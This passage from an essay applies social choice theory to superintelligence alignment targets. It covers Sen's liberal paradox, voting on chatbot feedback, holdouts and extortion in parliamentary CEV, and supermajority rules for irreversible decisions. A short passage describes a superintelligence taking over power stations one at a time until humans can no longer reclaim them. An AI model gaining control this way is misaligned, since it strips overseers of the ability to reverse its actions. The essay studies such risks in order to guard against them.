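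Excluding only malicious wishes wouldn't resolve the paradox. Prude isn't malicious, since he wants to protect Lewd from the book, and Lewd may sincerely believe that reading it would do Prude good. If both mean well, the machine still counts all of their wishes.

Designers could instead narrow the rights. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) includes a proof that rights and a weak form of the Pareto condition are compatible if you have the last word only over choices that leave everybody else's utility unchanged. In the simplest case, society's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's, so if only yours changes, society's ranking of the two options follows yours. But then neither Prude nor Lewd has any right over the book, because each cares whether the other reads it. You would have a right to choose pink walls only if none of your neighbours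 cared about them, so the right would not protect you from neighbours who objected.

Another option is to ask whether a change reduces other people's *welfare*, whatever they prefer. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) formalises Mill's view along these lines. A change qualifies if everyone in some group favours it, at least one of them strictly, and it doesn't lower the welfare of anyone outside the group. If Prude and Lewd's opinions about each other's reading don't affect their welfare, Lewd may start reading even though Prude disapproves.

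But this doesn't remove the cycle if the group can include everyone. Both men favour moving from "Lewd reads" to "Prude reads", so that change qualifies. Prude favours moving from there to "nobody reads", and Lewd loses only the satisfaction of having corrupted him, so that change qualifies too. Then Lewd may start reading again. To stop the cycle, the rule has to judge changes by welfare rather than preferences even when people agree, and reject the change both men want on the grounds that it isn't good for them.

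### Who decides what is nosy

Each filter would also discard wishes that many people think should count. The table compares three of them.

| Wish | Ignore all wishes about how others live | Ignore only malicious wishes | Count only wishes that protect a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude wants Lewd not to read the book | Ignored | Counts | Ignored, unless books can harm their readers |
| Bob wants heretics to suffer | Ignored | Ignored, unless justice is an acceptable motive | Ignored |
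| A stranger wants a man to stop beating his wife | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| An activist wants farmers to stop hurting pigs | Ignored | Counts | Counts, if pigs can be victims |

The activist has the most to lose from the first filter. If the machine ignores the stranger's wish, the wife's own wishes still count. But pigs have no vote, so if the machine discards the activist's wish, its calculations may not represent them at all. Under CEV, by contrast, a strong objection like the activist's could outweigh many weaker wishes. Cederborg's rule is narrower than the first filter because it allows wishes that express concern for a person's wellbeing.

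Whether the activist's wish is nosy therefore depends on whether animals matter in their own right, which is much of what the activist and the farmer disagree about. Slaveholders could likewise have dismissed abolitionists as meddling in how others ran their plantations. That description seems absurd only to someone who already accepts that the enslaved people mattered in their own right.

If a majority decides which wishes are nosy, a country of meat-eaters can dismiss the activist's objection without voting on whether the animals are treated cruelly. If the designers decide, their views on animals bind everyone. Sen's proposal has the advantage that people withdraw their own wishes. But a liberal activist withdraws only wishes that conflict with other people's private spheres, so somebody must first decide whether what a farmer does in his own barn is private.

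The science site Mapping Ignorance reports a result by the philosopher Hun Chung showing that rights can still conflict with the Pareto condition when people understand the same events differently. So the conflict could remain even if everyone described the situation in their own terms, which might seem fairer because the farmer sees property where the activist sees a victim.

Extrapolation could remove some nosy wishes without anyone having to list them. Arbital's embittered campaigner against green shoes would give up the campaign, whereas a campaigner against cruelty might examine their own emotions and find mostly compassion. This at least gives a reason to treat them differently. But Sen's theorem applies to extrapolated wishes as much as to stated ones, so the paradox still arises if, after ideal reflection, Prude still worries about Lewd and Lewd still wants to broaden Prude's mind.

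Changing the definition of freedom may not resolve the paradox either. The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account treats people as free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, which is an attractive standard for anyone living alongside a superintelligence. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and leads to a version of the same paradox. It also questions whether the usual solutions, which restrict the preferences people may have, are easily available here.

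### Training one chatbot for everyone

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments. Mishra concludes that a democratic version of this method can't guarantee that it will respect more than one person's private ethical preferences, whatever everyone else prefers. For instance, a student might not want a chatbot to use language she considers racist, and might think other people should have no say in what it says to her.

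Mishra's example has two judges and three possible outputs about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, or its agenda is too complicated for either label. The first judge ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". The second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra gives each judge one private choice, the first between "fascist" and "complicated" and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated", and says that the result is inconsistent.

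These rankings don't produce Sen's paradox, though. The private choices rank "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist". Both judges agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", so the model can answer "not fascist" without breaking any condition.

The paradox would arise with a different second judge, one who dislikes evasive answers and ranks the outputs, from best to worst, "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated". The first judge's private choice rules out "fascist", and the second's rules out "complicated". Both judges prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", which rules out "not fascist" as well. So the theorem applies to feedback on chatbots, though the published example doesn't show it.

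Mishra also claims that any model trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This doesn't follow from Sen's theorem, which shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. If the judges care only about the answers they receive themselves, and the model can answer each of them differently, it can satisfy them all.

Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build a family of models, each aligned with a particular group of users. Separate models would help the student. They would help less with people who object to what other people's chatbots tell them, as parents, governments and political campaigners often do. Even if the second judge had a model that always gave a verdict, the first judge would still want to change it. Conitzer and colleagues later made a broader case for social choice theory that doesn't depend on Sen's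 theorem.

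## Holdouts, extortion and malicious veto-holders

A nosy preference gives its holder little power until they can block something. Suppose a reservoir needs the consent of everyone in a valley, and three people refuse. Ana would rather keep her house than share in the benefits. Ben wants the reservoir but refuses because he thinks the others will pay him to agree. Cleo hates her neighbours and wants them to go thirsty.

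| | Better off with the reservoir? | What would win consent | What happens if the machine ignores the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a sincere objector | No | High compensation, or nothing at all | She loses her home |
| Ben, a holdout | Yes | A larger share | He gains anyway |
| Cleo, who wants others harmed | No, because her neighbours gain | Some other harm to them, or a bribe | She misses the pleasure of their thirst |

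All three cast the same vote, so a rule that counts only votes treats them alike.

### How ten people can sink a project

Suppose a project is worth 100 and needs the consent of ten people. An equal split would give each person 10. If each demands 15, the demands total 150 and the project fails, although all ten could have gained.

This can happen even if nobody is foolish. If the other nine ask for 9 each, the tenth can ask for 19 and get it. But if nine people ask for 15 each, their demands exceed the 100 available, so the tenth gains nothing by asking for less. Four of the ten would have to ask for nothing for the other six to get their 15.

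Larger groups are less likely to reach agreement. Suppose each person's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 22, so the average is 11, slightly more than an equal share of 10. If ten people share a project worth 100, their demands fit within that total about 31 per cent of the time. If 1,000 people share a project worth 10,000, their demands fit about three times in ten million.

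Developers who assemble land for a railway face this problem. The last owner to sell can ask for nearly everything the project is worth, so every owner has a reason to wait. The usual remedy is compulsory purchase, which replaces a property rule with a liability rule. A public authority takes the land and pays the owner, typically close to market value. The owner can challenge the price but can't refuse the sale. This stops Ben from holding out, but it can also hurt Ana. If her home is worth 12 to her but 3 on the market, being paid market value leaves her 9 worse off. Her demand for 12 would have looked much like a holdout's demand for 15.

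Governments that can't repay their debts also face holdouts. If most creditors accept less, the government can better afford to pay the rest in full, so each creditor would like the others to take the loss. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, creditors holding more than 90% of the debt eventually swapped their bonds for new ones worth much less. A few investment funds refused, sued in New York and settled in 2016 on far better terms.

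Many governments now include collective action clauses in their bonds. These let a supermajority of bondholders, often 75 per cent, accept new terms on behalf of everyone. Older clauses counted votes separately for each bond issue, so a fund could block the deal for a small issue by buying just over a quarter of it. Some newer clauses pool the votes across issues.

A collective action clause doesn't need an official to set the price, because the creditors who vote for the terms are also bound by them. This protects the minority only if its interests resemble the majority's. Bondholders mostly want money, but people deciding what a superintelligence should do want many different things, so three quarters of them could accept terms that suit nobody else.

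### Bargaining as if by lot

Cleo is harder to deal with than Ben, and one version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have given people like her enormous power. That version grew out of a proposal for individuals who are unsure which moral theory is right. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in 2009 that they imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that the winner is drawn by lot, with an option that gets 30 per cent of the votes having a 30 per cent chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

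The pretence stops a bloc with 51 per cent of the delegates from ignoring everyone else. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has 40 per cent confidence in a theory that favours pork pie, but the theories that share the other 60 per cent condemn pork, and one of them also condemns clams. They think the delegates would probably settle on lentil curry, which few of them like best but none strongly opposes. They argue that even a large majority would make concessions to small minorities, until no ballot in the lottery was for an option the majority badly wanted to avoid.

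In Yudkowsky's parliamentary CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Each person on Earth has one delegate, who represents their extrapolated wishes. In the version that Cederborg analyses, the delegates vote once, on which AI to build next. They expect that if they can't agree, there will be a lottery that might impose any one person's wishes on everybody, which is the random-dictator baseline.

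In 2023 Cederborg pointed out what this does when some people want others to suffer. Yudkowsky then added a note to Arbital with figures that make the problem easy to see. Suppose that 99 per cent of people want heaven for everyone, and 1 per cent want hell for everyone but themselves. If nothing is worth 0, heaven +1 and hell −100, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

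to each of the 99 per cent. This is worse than nothing, so they would concede all the resources in the universe to avoid it.

The other 99 per cent would concede that at most, and the 1 per cent might settle for less, since they give up only a 1 per cent chance of getting their way. But the danger doesn't depend on these figures. If a share q of people want hell, and hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 1 − q(1 + h) to everyone else, which is negative when q exceeds 1/(1 + h).

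| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Share of people who could claim everything | Out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 50% | just over 4 billion |
| 100 | 0.99% | about 79 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 800,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | about 8,000 |
| 8 billion | one person | 1 |

Smaller groups also benefit. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good and one person in 1,000 wants it, the others would give up about a tenth of heaven to be safe from it. Cederborg writes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that people get more power the more harm they want to inflict.

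People might even agree to be hurt. In the earlier example, the delegates of the fanatics' victims accepted a lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of a far worse one. The victims also have reasons to turn on each other. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines fanatics who want to punish all heretics, half of whom would be willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare the converts if they vote to punish the rest. The willing half accept because it is their only way to be sure of escaping.

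But nobody would hold the lottery. If the delegates in Yudkowsky's example made no deal, heaven would win with 99 per cent of the vote. They make concessions to avoid a danger they believe in only because the designers misled them about how the vote works.

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail in his parliament, though he had no full definition of it. A ban wouldn't help against the 1 per cent, because Yudkowsky specifies that they want hell for its own sake and not as a negotiating tactic. They would vote for it even if nobody offered them anything. One commenter on Bostrom's model suggests replacing the delegates with simple algorithms. These would find it harder to invent clever threats, but they could still vote for hell.

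Another commenter objects that Cederborg's case is a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of enormous harm determines a decision. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser punishment the fanatics offer may already be close to it. A person whose worst possible outcome is −100 would sensibly prefer a 1 per cent chance of −100 to a certain −90. Cederborg replies that one in 100 isn't a tiny chance, and that a clever AI could always devise something far worse than the punishment on offer. The commenter seems right that a limit would reduce how much cruelty people accept. But the 1 per cent could still take every resource if the limit were −100, because Yudkowsky's example assumes nothing worse than that.

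Yudkowsky conceded the point and wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, isn't clever enough to implement CEV. Cederborg adds in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that the flaw went unnoticed for many years in a fairly prominent proposal. It may have been missed partly because the parliament, like equal variance, is much safer when one person uses it to choose between moral theories.

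### Refusing a benefit and threatening a harm

Whether a veto-holder can threaten a harm or only withhold a benefit depends on the baseline, what happens without a deal. If Ben blocks the reservoir, his neighbours are no worse off than they were before. But if the 1 per cent refuse a deal in parliamentary CEV, everyone else faces a chance of hell.

Suppose the 99 per cent need the consent of the 1 per cent to get heaven.

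| What happens without consent | Value to each of the 99 per cent | Most that each would concede |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery, with hell at −100 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Lottery, with hell at −1,000 | −9.01 | 10.01 |

When nothing happens without consent, a holdout can still demand almost the entire gain, but nobody would agree to end up below zero. In the last row, by contrast, people would accept a future nine units below zero.

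A veto that lets its holder withhold a benefit can also become a power to harm, even if nobody changes the rule. Suppose a superintelligence needs everyone's consent to start a medical service and again each year to continue it. A refusal at the start withholds a benefit, but a later refusal could kill people who have come to depend on the service. Poland's liberum veto was dangerous for a similar reason, because a single deputy could end a session of parliament and void everything it had passed.

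People can make threats without holding a veto. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless someone who does care gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. An ordinary trade doesn't have this effect, because both sides prefer it to no trade.

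Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of people carrying out threats could greatly reduce the expected value of the future. Suppose 99 per cent of resources produce one unit of good each, and the other 1 per cent are used to carry out threats, doing 100 units of harm each. The average value is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so the harm slightly outweighs all the good. On some moral views, extra happiness can't make up for this harm, because the value of good things has an upper limit and harms are counted separately.

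People with good values might lose a lot even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such people may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion. Better technology wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A superintelligence might help people trade by making contracts impossible to break, but someone like Alice could presumably use the same methods to bind herself to a threat.

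It is hard to know how likely any of this is. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that people publish little on the subject for fear of encouraging threats. They recommend trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires sacrifices. But they doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent them while remaining stable and acceptable to everyone.

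### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy for malicious bargaining is to make the default outcome harmless. If nothing happens when the delegates disagree, a delegate who wants to create hell cannot use that wish as leverage. Designers would also have to replace the vote, because if they dropped only the lottery, a cruel 51 per cent could again impose its will on everyone else.

"Nothing happens" may also be impossible to use as a fallback once people rely on the machine. One commenter on Bostrom's model proposes falling back on a typical person's life, which includes kindness to family and small wrongs such as white lies and minor tax cheating, but not murder. The equivalent for humanity might be that ordinary life goes on. But Cleo could spoil that baseline by building a weapon before the negotiations start, so that ordinary life already includes it.

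Designers could respond by asking how well off everyone would be if the person making the demand had never existed. This test identifies Cleo as an extortionist, since her weapon would not exist without her. But it also wrongly identifies Ana as one. If she had never existed, her house might not stand in the way of the reservoir, so her refusal to sell would count as harming her neighbours. The test works only if people have already agreed what belongs to whom.

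Another remedy is to remove harmful options before anyone bargains. Under the proportional veto, the 99 per cent could strike out hell, because they only need to agree that more than 1 per cent of the options are better. If they value the worst remaining option at −5, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 to them, and the 1 per cent can extract at most 6 per cent of heaven.

This works less well when the fanatics target fewer people. If they want to hurt only one person in 1,000, the victims can rule out only about the worst 0.1 per cent of options, and the fanatics can ask for a cruelty that remains. An individual veto over harm to one's own body would protect these victims better, provided a threshold stopped holdouts from vetoing actions over tiny risks.

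Designers could go further and exclude the fanatics from the parliament. But if the delegates can do this, they may exclude others too. A participant in two workshops on Bostrom's model reports that, similarly, when the parliament votes on a successor AI, a majority can choose one that represents only that majority, and that no voting system the group tried reliably prevented this.

Compensation set by a third party works best against holdouts. If the project worth 100 costs each of the ten people 3, a superintelligence could pay each of them 3, even if Ben demands 15, and have 70 left to share out.

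The same method fails badly with Cleo. If the superintelligence pays her for the pleasure she misses when her neighbours have water, it will pay her more the more she hates them, as parliamentary CEV would. Paying her nothing is surely better, but it requires a moral judgement that this kind of loss doesn't count, and the superintelligence can't reach that judgement by measuring how much she loses.

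### Could a superintelligence tell them apart?

A superintelligence could also ignore any objection people make for gain. The test is simple in principle. An objection counts if the person would still refuse when nobody could pay them to change their mind, as Ana would but Ben wouldn't.

Ordinary negotiators can't apply this test because people hide what they want. A commenter on Bostrom's model predicts that every delegate would exaggerate their position. Someone whose true support for a bill is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 would claim it was 0, because a promise to move to 1 would then win more in return. Another commenter replies that the designers can simply require delegates to show their true preferences. A superintelligence that read minds could enforce that requirement.

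Even accurate mind-reading wouldn't put everyone in a single category, because people can have several motives at once. If Ana values her home at 12 and demands 15, she is sincere about most of the price and strategic about the rest. The machine could pay her 12. A harder case is someone who is offered 1 out of the 100 while the other nine get 11 each. She might refuse because the split is unfair, even though she would gain from it and doesn't expect a better offer. If the machine dismissed her as a holdout, it could keep proposing lopsided splits and treat each one as if nobody had objected.

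Some people don't know which kind of objector they are. Cederborg describes two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it. Jeff actually wants everyone to have the correct morality, and he assumes that other people would protect animals if they knew more. If he learned that most people would go on eating meat after hearing all the facts, he would want them punished. Cederborg thinks it is essentially impossible to tell the two apart in a political conversation, so it is fair to treat everybody there as a Todd. That assumption would be dangerous in parliamentary CEV, because one Jeff would have far more power than a large number of Todds.

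A superintelligence could probably predict how Jeff would react. But he hasn't yet formed the wish to punish anyone, and he might be appalled to hear that he would. Extrapolation is supposed to improve people's wishes by giving them more knowledge, but in Jeff's case more knowledge would make him malicious. He therefore counts as a sincere objector if the superintelligence judges him on his present wishes, and as a malicious one if it judges him on his extrapolated wishes.

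Even a very accurate machine would make many mistakes. Suppose a million people object to a project. 10,000 are sincere, and 990,000 are holdouts who object to get a larger payment. If the machine judges each person correctly 99 per cent of the time, it upholds 9,900 sincere objections and overrules 100, but it also upholds the objections of 9,900 holdouts. Half of the objections it upholds therefore come from holdouts, and under unanimity rule any one of them blocks the project. Designers could make the machine demand stronger evidence of sincerity, but it would then overrule more sincere objectors.

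These errors have different victims. If the machine mistakes Ben for a sincere objector, his neighbours lose the reservoir or pay too much for it. If it mistakes Ana for a holdout, she loses her home at a price she would never have accepted, and protesting won't help her, because a holdout would protest too. If it mistakes Todd for Jeff and ignores his wishes, Todd may lose very little, but the animals lose someone who would have spoken for them.

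## Whether irreversible actions should need wider consent

If a superintelligence wrongly dismisses Ana as a holdout and floods her valley, paying her more later won't restore her house. Many people think such decisions should need broader agreement than ones a later vote could undo. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau suggested requiring a majority closer to unanimity for graver decisions and accepting a smaller one for more urgent decisions. These two rules conflict when a decision is both grave and urgent.

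Constitutions mostly follow the maxim that graver decisions need wider agreement. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, note that most countries require a supermajority to change theirs. Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, quote the biologist Richard Dawkins, who defends the high bar because constitutional changes "are for keeps". But the United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. An amendment lasts largely because repealing it takes another supermajority, so the voting rule creates much of the permanence that is supposed to justify it. An action that nobody could physically undo is a better test of whether irreversible decisions need wider consent.

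### What waiting is worth

Suppose an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Waiting will reveal which value is correct, but it will reduce the benefit by a tenth.

| Choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, irreversibly | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Wait, then act only if it is good | +9 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Act now, and reverse it at a cost of 1 if it is bad | +10 | −1 | 6.7 |

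In this example, waiting is better than acting irreversibly by 2.3, even though the action is probably good. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open its option value, and Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. Acting irreversibly is better than waiting only if the chance that the action is good exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Acting reversibly is better than waiting as long as the loss from reversing the action is less than about 2.3.

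Waiting has this value only if people learn something while they wait. Messner and Polborn describe a model by the economist Bruno Strulovici in which people learn about a risky project only while they are trying it, and voters always give up on the experiment too early. A superintelligence could sometimes let people learn from a small trial first, but it couldn't test a change to the climate on only half the planet.

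### How waiting changes the way people vote

Option value explains why one person might wait. Messner and Polborn try to provide the further argument needed to show why a group should need more than a simple majority to act.

In their model, a project costs everybody the same amount in each of two periods. In each period, every person also has an even chance of being a winner, who receives 1. People know whether they are winners now but not whether they will be later. If the project passes in the first period, it stays in place. If it fails, the group votes again in the second.

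In a large group, a good project costs each person 0.2 per period and a bad one costs 0.8. Either project gives people 0.5 per period on average, so the good one is worth +0.3 per period and the bad one −0.3. The table shows how the good project looks to people who lose from it today, and how the bad one looks to people who gain from it today.

| | Good project, today's losers | Bad project, today's winners |
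|---|---|---|
| Passing it now | −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1 | +0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Waiting, under majority rule | half of +0.3 = +0.15 | half of −0.3 = −0.15 |
| Waiting, under a two-thirds rule | about 0 | about 0 |

Under majority rule, a project that fails today has about an even chance of passing next time. Today's losers vote against the good project because they hope it will pass later, when they may be winners. Today's winners vote for the bad project because it may pass later anyway, and they would rather it pass while they gain from it. Under a two-thirds rule, a project that fails today will almost certainly fail again, since only about half of a large group are winners at any time. Both groups then change their votes, so the good project passes unanimously and nobody supports the bad one.

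Messner and Polborn find that if a project's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (63.6 per cent) and two thirds. Majority rule would be best if people had to decide once and for all, but here it is the worst rule they consider, worse even than unanimity.

The exact threshold matters little for a superintelligence. If each of eight billion people has an independent even chance of gaining from a project, the winners will practically never reach 51 per cent. Any threshold from 51 per cent to unanimity then passes only projects that nearly everyone supports, so all these thresholds do about equally well.

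The argument also weakens if people already know how a project will affect them in future. If they know for certain, majority rule is best again. If winners can compensate losers, any majority rule leads people to accept good projects and reject bad ones, so a superintelligence that arranged such payments would remove much of the reason for a supermajority.

This argument also probably doesn't depend on irreversibility. When Messner and Polborn let the group cancel a project in the second period, with cancellation needing the same supermajority as approval, the best threshold stays above majority rule and may rise, to somewhere below three quarters. If a majority can easily cancel whatever it passes, people vote for what suits them today and ignore a project's long-term drawbacks. A supermajority rule makes today's decision last, so they have to consider both periods.

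### When only one option is permanent

Irreversibility matters more in Moldovanu and Rosar's model of decisions like Brexit. People vote repeatedly on whether to leave a union, and leaving is permanent. In each period, each person either gains or loses half a unit from leaving. Majority rule would be best if leaving were reversible. Because it isn't, the best threshold for leaving is one half plus the option value of staying.

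The two models give different results for reversible decisions because they make different assumptions about stakes. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, winners and losers always have the same amount at stake, so the option most people prefer is the better one, whereas in Messner and Polborn's, a majority can gain a little while a minority loses a lot.

Moldovanu and Rosar's equation has a simple solution if the share of winners in each period is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If the whole future matters w times as much as the present period, the best threshold is

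√(1 + w) / (1 + √(1 + w)).

The threshold is one half when w is 0. It rises to two thirds if the future matters three times as much as the present, and to 10/11, or 91 per cent, if it matters 99 times as much. It approaches unanimity as w grows. Sometimes no majority is large enough to justify leaving. If winners will make up only 40 per cent of people on average, and the future matters more than five times as much as the present, the group should stay even if everyone would gain from leaving today.

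Supporters of a permanent action also need to win only once. Before the 2016 referendum, the Leave campaigner Nigel Farage said that a 52–48 win for Remain would be "unfinished business". Leave then won with 51.9 per cent. If the share of winners varies as in the formula, a two-thirds rule stops a permanent action two times in three, but it has a 98 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten votes, which a superintelligence could hold in a day.

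Repeated votes can also lead people to approve a permanent action even when everyone would do better never to take it. If people expect the action to pass soon anyway, those who would gain from acting today have little reason to hold out. Moldovanu and Rosar show that requiring a majority in two consecutive votes prevents this, though it can delay actions that are worth taking. They prefer a rule under which the matter is settled only if one side wins by a stated margin, and otherwise everyone votes again later.

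They also find that a threshold set too low can do much more harm than one set too high. When a permanent action is usually a good idea, a very high threshold does less harm than one might expect, because some people who would lose from the action today vote for it rather than wait years for another chance.

### Where 64 per cent comes from

Voting cycles provide another argument for supermajorities. When Ana, Ben and Cleo chose between ageing, energy and space travel, each option lost to another by two votes to one. Such a cycle wastes time if people can reverse their decisions, but if one decision is permanent, they are left with whichever option happened to be ahead.

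A threshold above two thirds would break that cycle, but MacIver (2017) points out that longer cycles need higher thresholds. Suppose 100 people rank 100 options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option. Every option then loses to the one before it by 99 votes to 1, so only a unanimity rule prevents the cycle.

*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) proves that a threshold of 64 per cent is enough if people's attitudes are sufficiently similar. The proof assumes, roughly, that people favour options close to their own ideal, and that these ideals spread smoothly around a centre instead of forming separate camps. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no rival can get 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite outcome.

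Suppose people's ideals are spread evenly across a triangle and everybody votes for the option nearer to their own ideal. When the average ideal faces a rival, a straight line separates their supporters, and the average lies on its own supporters' side. The rival's side can cover at most 5/9 of the triangle, so the rival gets at most 56 per cent of the vote. In more than two dimensions the limit is higher, but it never reaches 64 per cent.

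The result does not hold if people fall into separate camps. If a third of people sit at each corner of an equilateral triangle, those at any two corners are closer to the point halfway between them than to the centre, so that point beats the centre with 67 per cent of the vote. People who disagree about whether a superintelligence should remake the world may be more like three camps than one crowd, so the 64 per cent rule offers them little assurance. The 64 per cent figure is close to Messner and Polborn's 63.6 per cent only by coincidence.

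### When waiting is permanent too

These arguments for a supermajority assume that people who wait can still act later, but patients die during deliberation and some opportunities never return. In the first example, waiting is better than acting irreversibly only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than three sevenths (43 per cent). If the opportunity disappears, waiting is worth nothing and acting is worth 4.

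So what matters is whether acting is *more* permanent than refusing.

| | Refusing is reversible | Refusing is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Acting is reversible | Majority rule | A minority may be enough to act |
| Acting is permanent | Supermajority needed to act | Majority rule |

When approving an action and rejecting it are both permanent, people face a single final vote. In Messner and Polborn's model, majority rule is then preferable if winners and losers have about equal stakes.

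The case where inaction is irreversible but action is not is less familiar. Suppose a species is dying out and a superintelligence could freeze some of its cells. People could throw the cells away later, but they couldn't recover them if nobody had kept any. Swapping the two options in Moldovanu and Rosar's model means that *refusing* to freeze the cells needs a supermajority. If the future matters three times as much as the present, a third of the voters should be able to order the freezing. CEV would often have a similar effect, because it requires less agreement to prevent a loss than to steer humanity.

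Most delays are only partly irreversible. A delayed cure, for example, comes too late only for the people who die in the meantime. The more people die waiting, the weaker the case for requiring a supermajority. The superintelligence can estimate the number of deaths, but people may disagree about how many deaths are worth accepting to keep an option open, and a supermajority rule favours those who would rather wait.

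### Who decides what counts as reversible

If permanent actions need more votes, supporters of an action have a reason to call it reversible, and opponents have a reason to call it permanent. Messner and Polborn doubt that a constitution could set a different threshold for each type of project, because people would fight over how to classify projects. They also doubt that it could set a higher threshold for a second attempt, since supporters could present an old project as a new one.

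If a majority decides which actions count as irreversible, it can avoid the supermajority requirement by declaring everything reversible, while a minority with that power can block nearly anything. A superintelligence would probably predict better than either group whether an action could be undone, but its prediction wouldn't settle how hard an action must be to undo before it counts as irreversible. Britain could apply to rejoin the European Union, for instance, but perhaps only on worse terms, and people would disagree about whether that makes its departure reversible.

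Reversal also depends on what people want afterwards. Suppose a drug made everyone content, and anyone could stop taking it at any time and its effects wore off if they did. If contented people never chose to stop, the decision to take it would be permanent in practice. The machine would have to count changes in people's wishes, as well as changes in the world, as part of an action's effect.

A series of reversible steps can also add up to a permanent change. A superintelligence might take over the world's power stations one at a time. Human engineers could take back any one of them, so each handover would look reversible and need only a majority. Once the last engineers had retired, nobody could take back any of the stations, though no single vote had approved that outcome.

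Small chances that a step can't be undone add up in the same way. If people have a 99 per cent chance of being able to undo each step, and the chances are independent, they have only a 37 per cent chance of being able to undo all 100 steps. A better test would therefore measure how hard it would be to return to the original starting point. Once that difficulty passed some limit, the next step would need wider consent, however small it was. As with a lifetime limit on risk, somebody would have to set the limit, and the last small step could need more votes than any of the large ones before it.

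### Consent in current proposals

The best-known proposal to require wide consent concerns whether to build a superintelligence at all. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing one until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000.

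The Statement treats building superintelligence as permanent and waiting as reversible. Its two conditions for building are scientific agreement that the machine would be controllable and public support. Neither can replace the other, since agreement among scientists wouldn't show that people want the machine, and a public vote wouldn't make it safe.

The Statement doesn't define "strong" buy-in or specify whose support counts and how long it must last. Strong buy-in might mean 60 per cent of Americans or 90 per cent of humanity. Duration matters because the public may be unable to withdraw its consent once someone has built a superintelligence. Moldovanu and Rosar's two consecutive votes would suit this case, because a single burst of enthusiasm wouldn't be enough for approval.

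*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll that the institute published alongside the Statement. Of those polled, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If building it required a two-thirds majority, 34 per cent would be enough to stop it, but Americans are only about 4 per cent of humanity. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 per cent support the current lack of regulation, but the other 95 per cent could include people who want both a race and some rules.

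Signatories disagree about how permanent the prohibition itself would be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls the Statement an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Either description could turn out to be right, because the prohibition ends if the two conditions are met but lasts forever if scientists never agree. People who would have lived longer with a superintelligence's help would then lose those extra years.

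Another approach is to make fewer decisions permanent. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) wants humanity to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, and many possible futures would remain open. MacAskill's ways to keep options open include preventing autocracy, slowing the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and making "explicitly temporary commitments". One such commitment might be a treaty that divides up nearby star systems for 50 years and then lapses.

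In January 2026 MacAskill followed this with *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. Any global convention would require the same choice of thresholds. An expiry date might make countries that had voted against the convention more willing to accept a threshold below unanimity.

### A schedule and two cases

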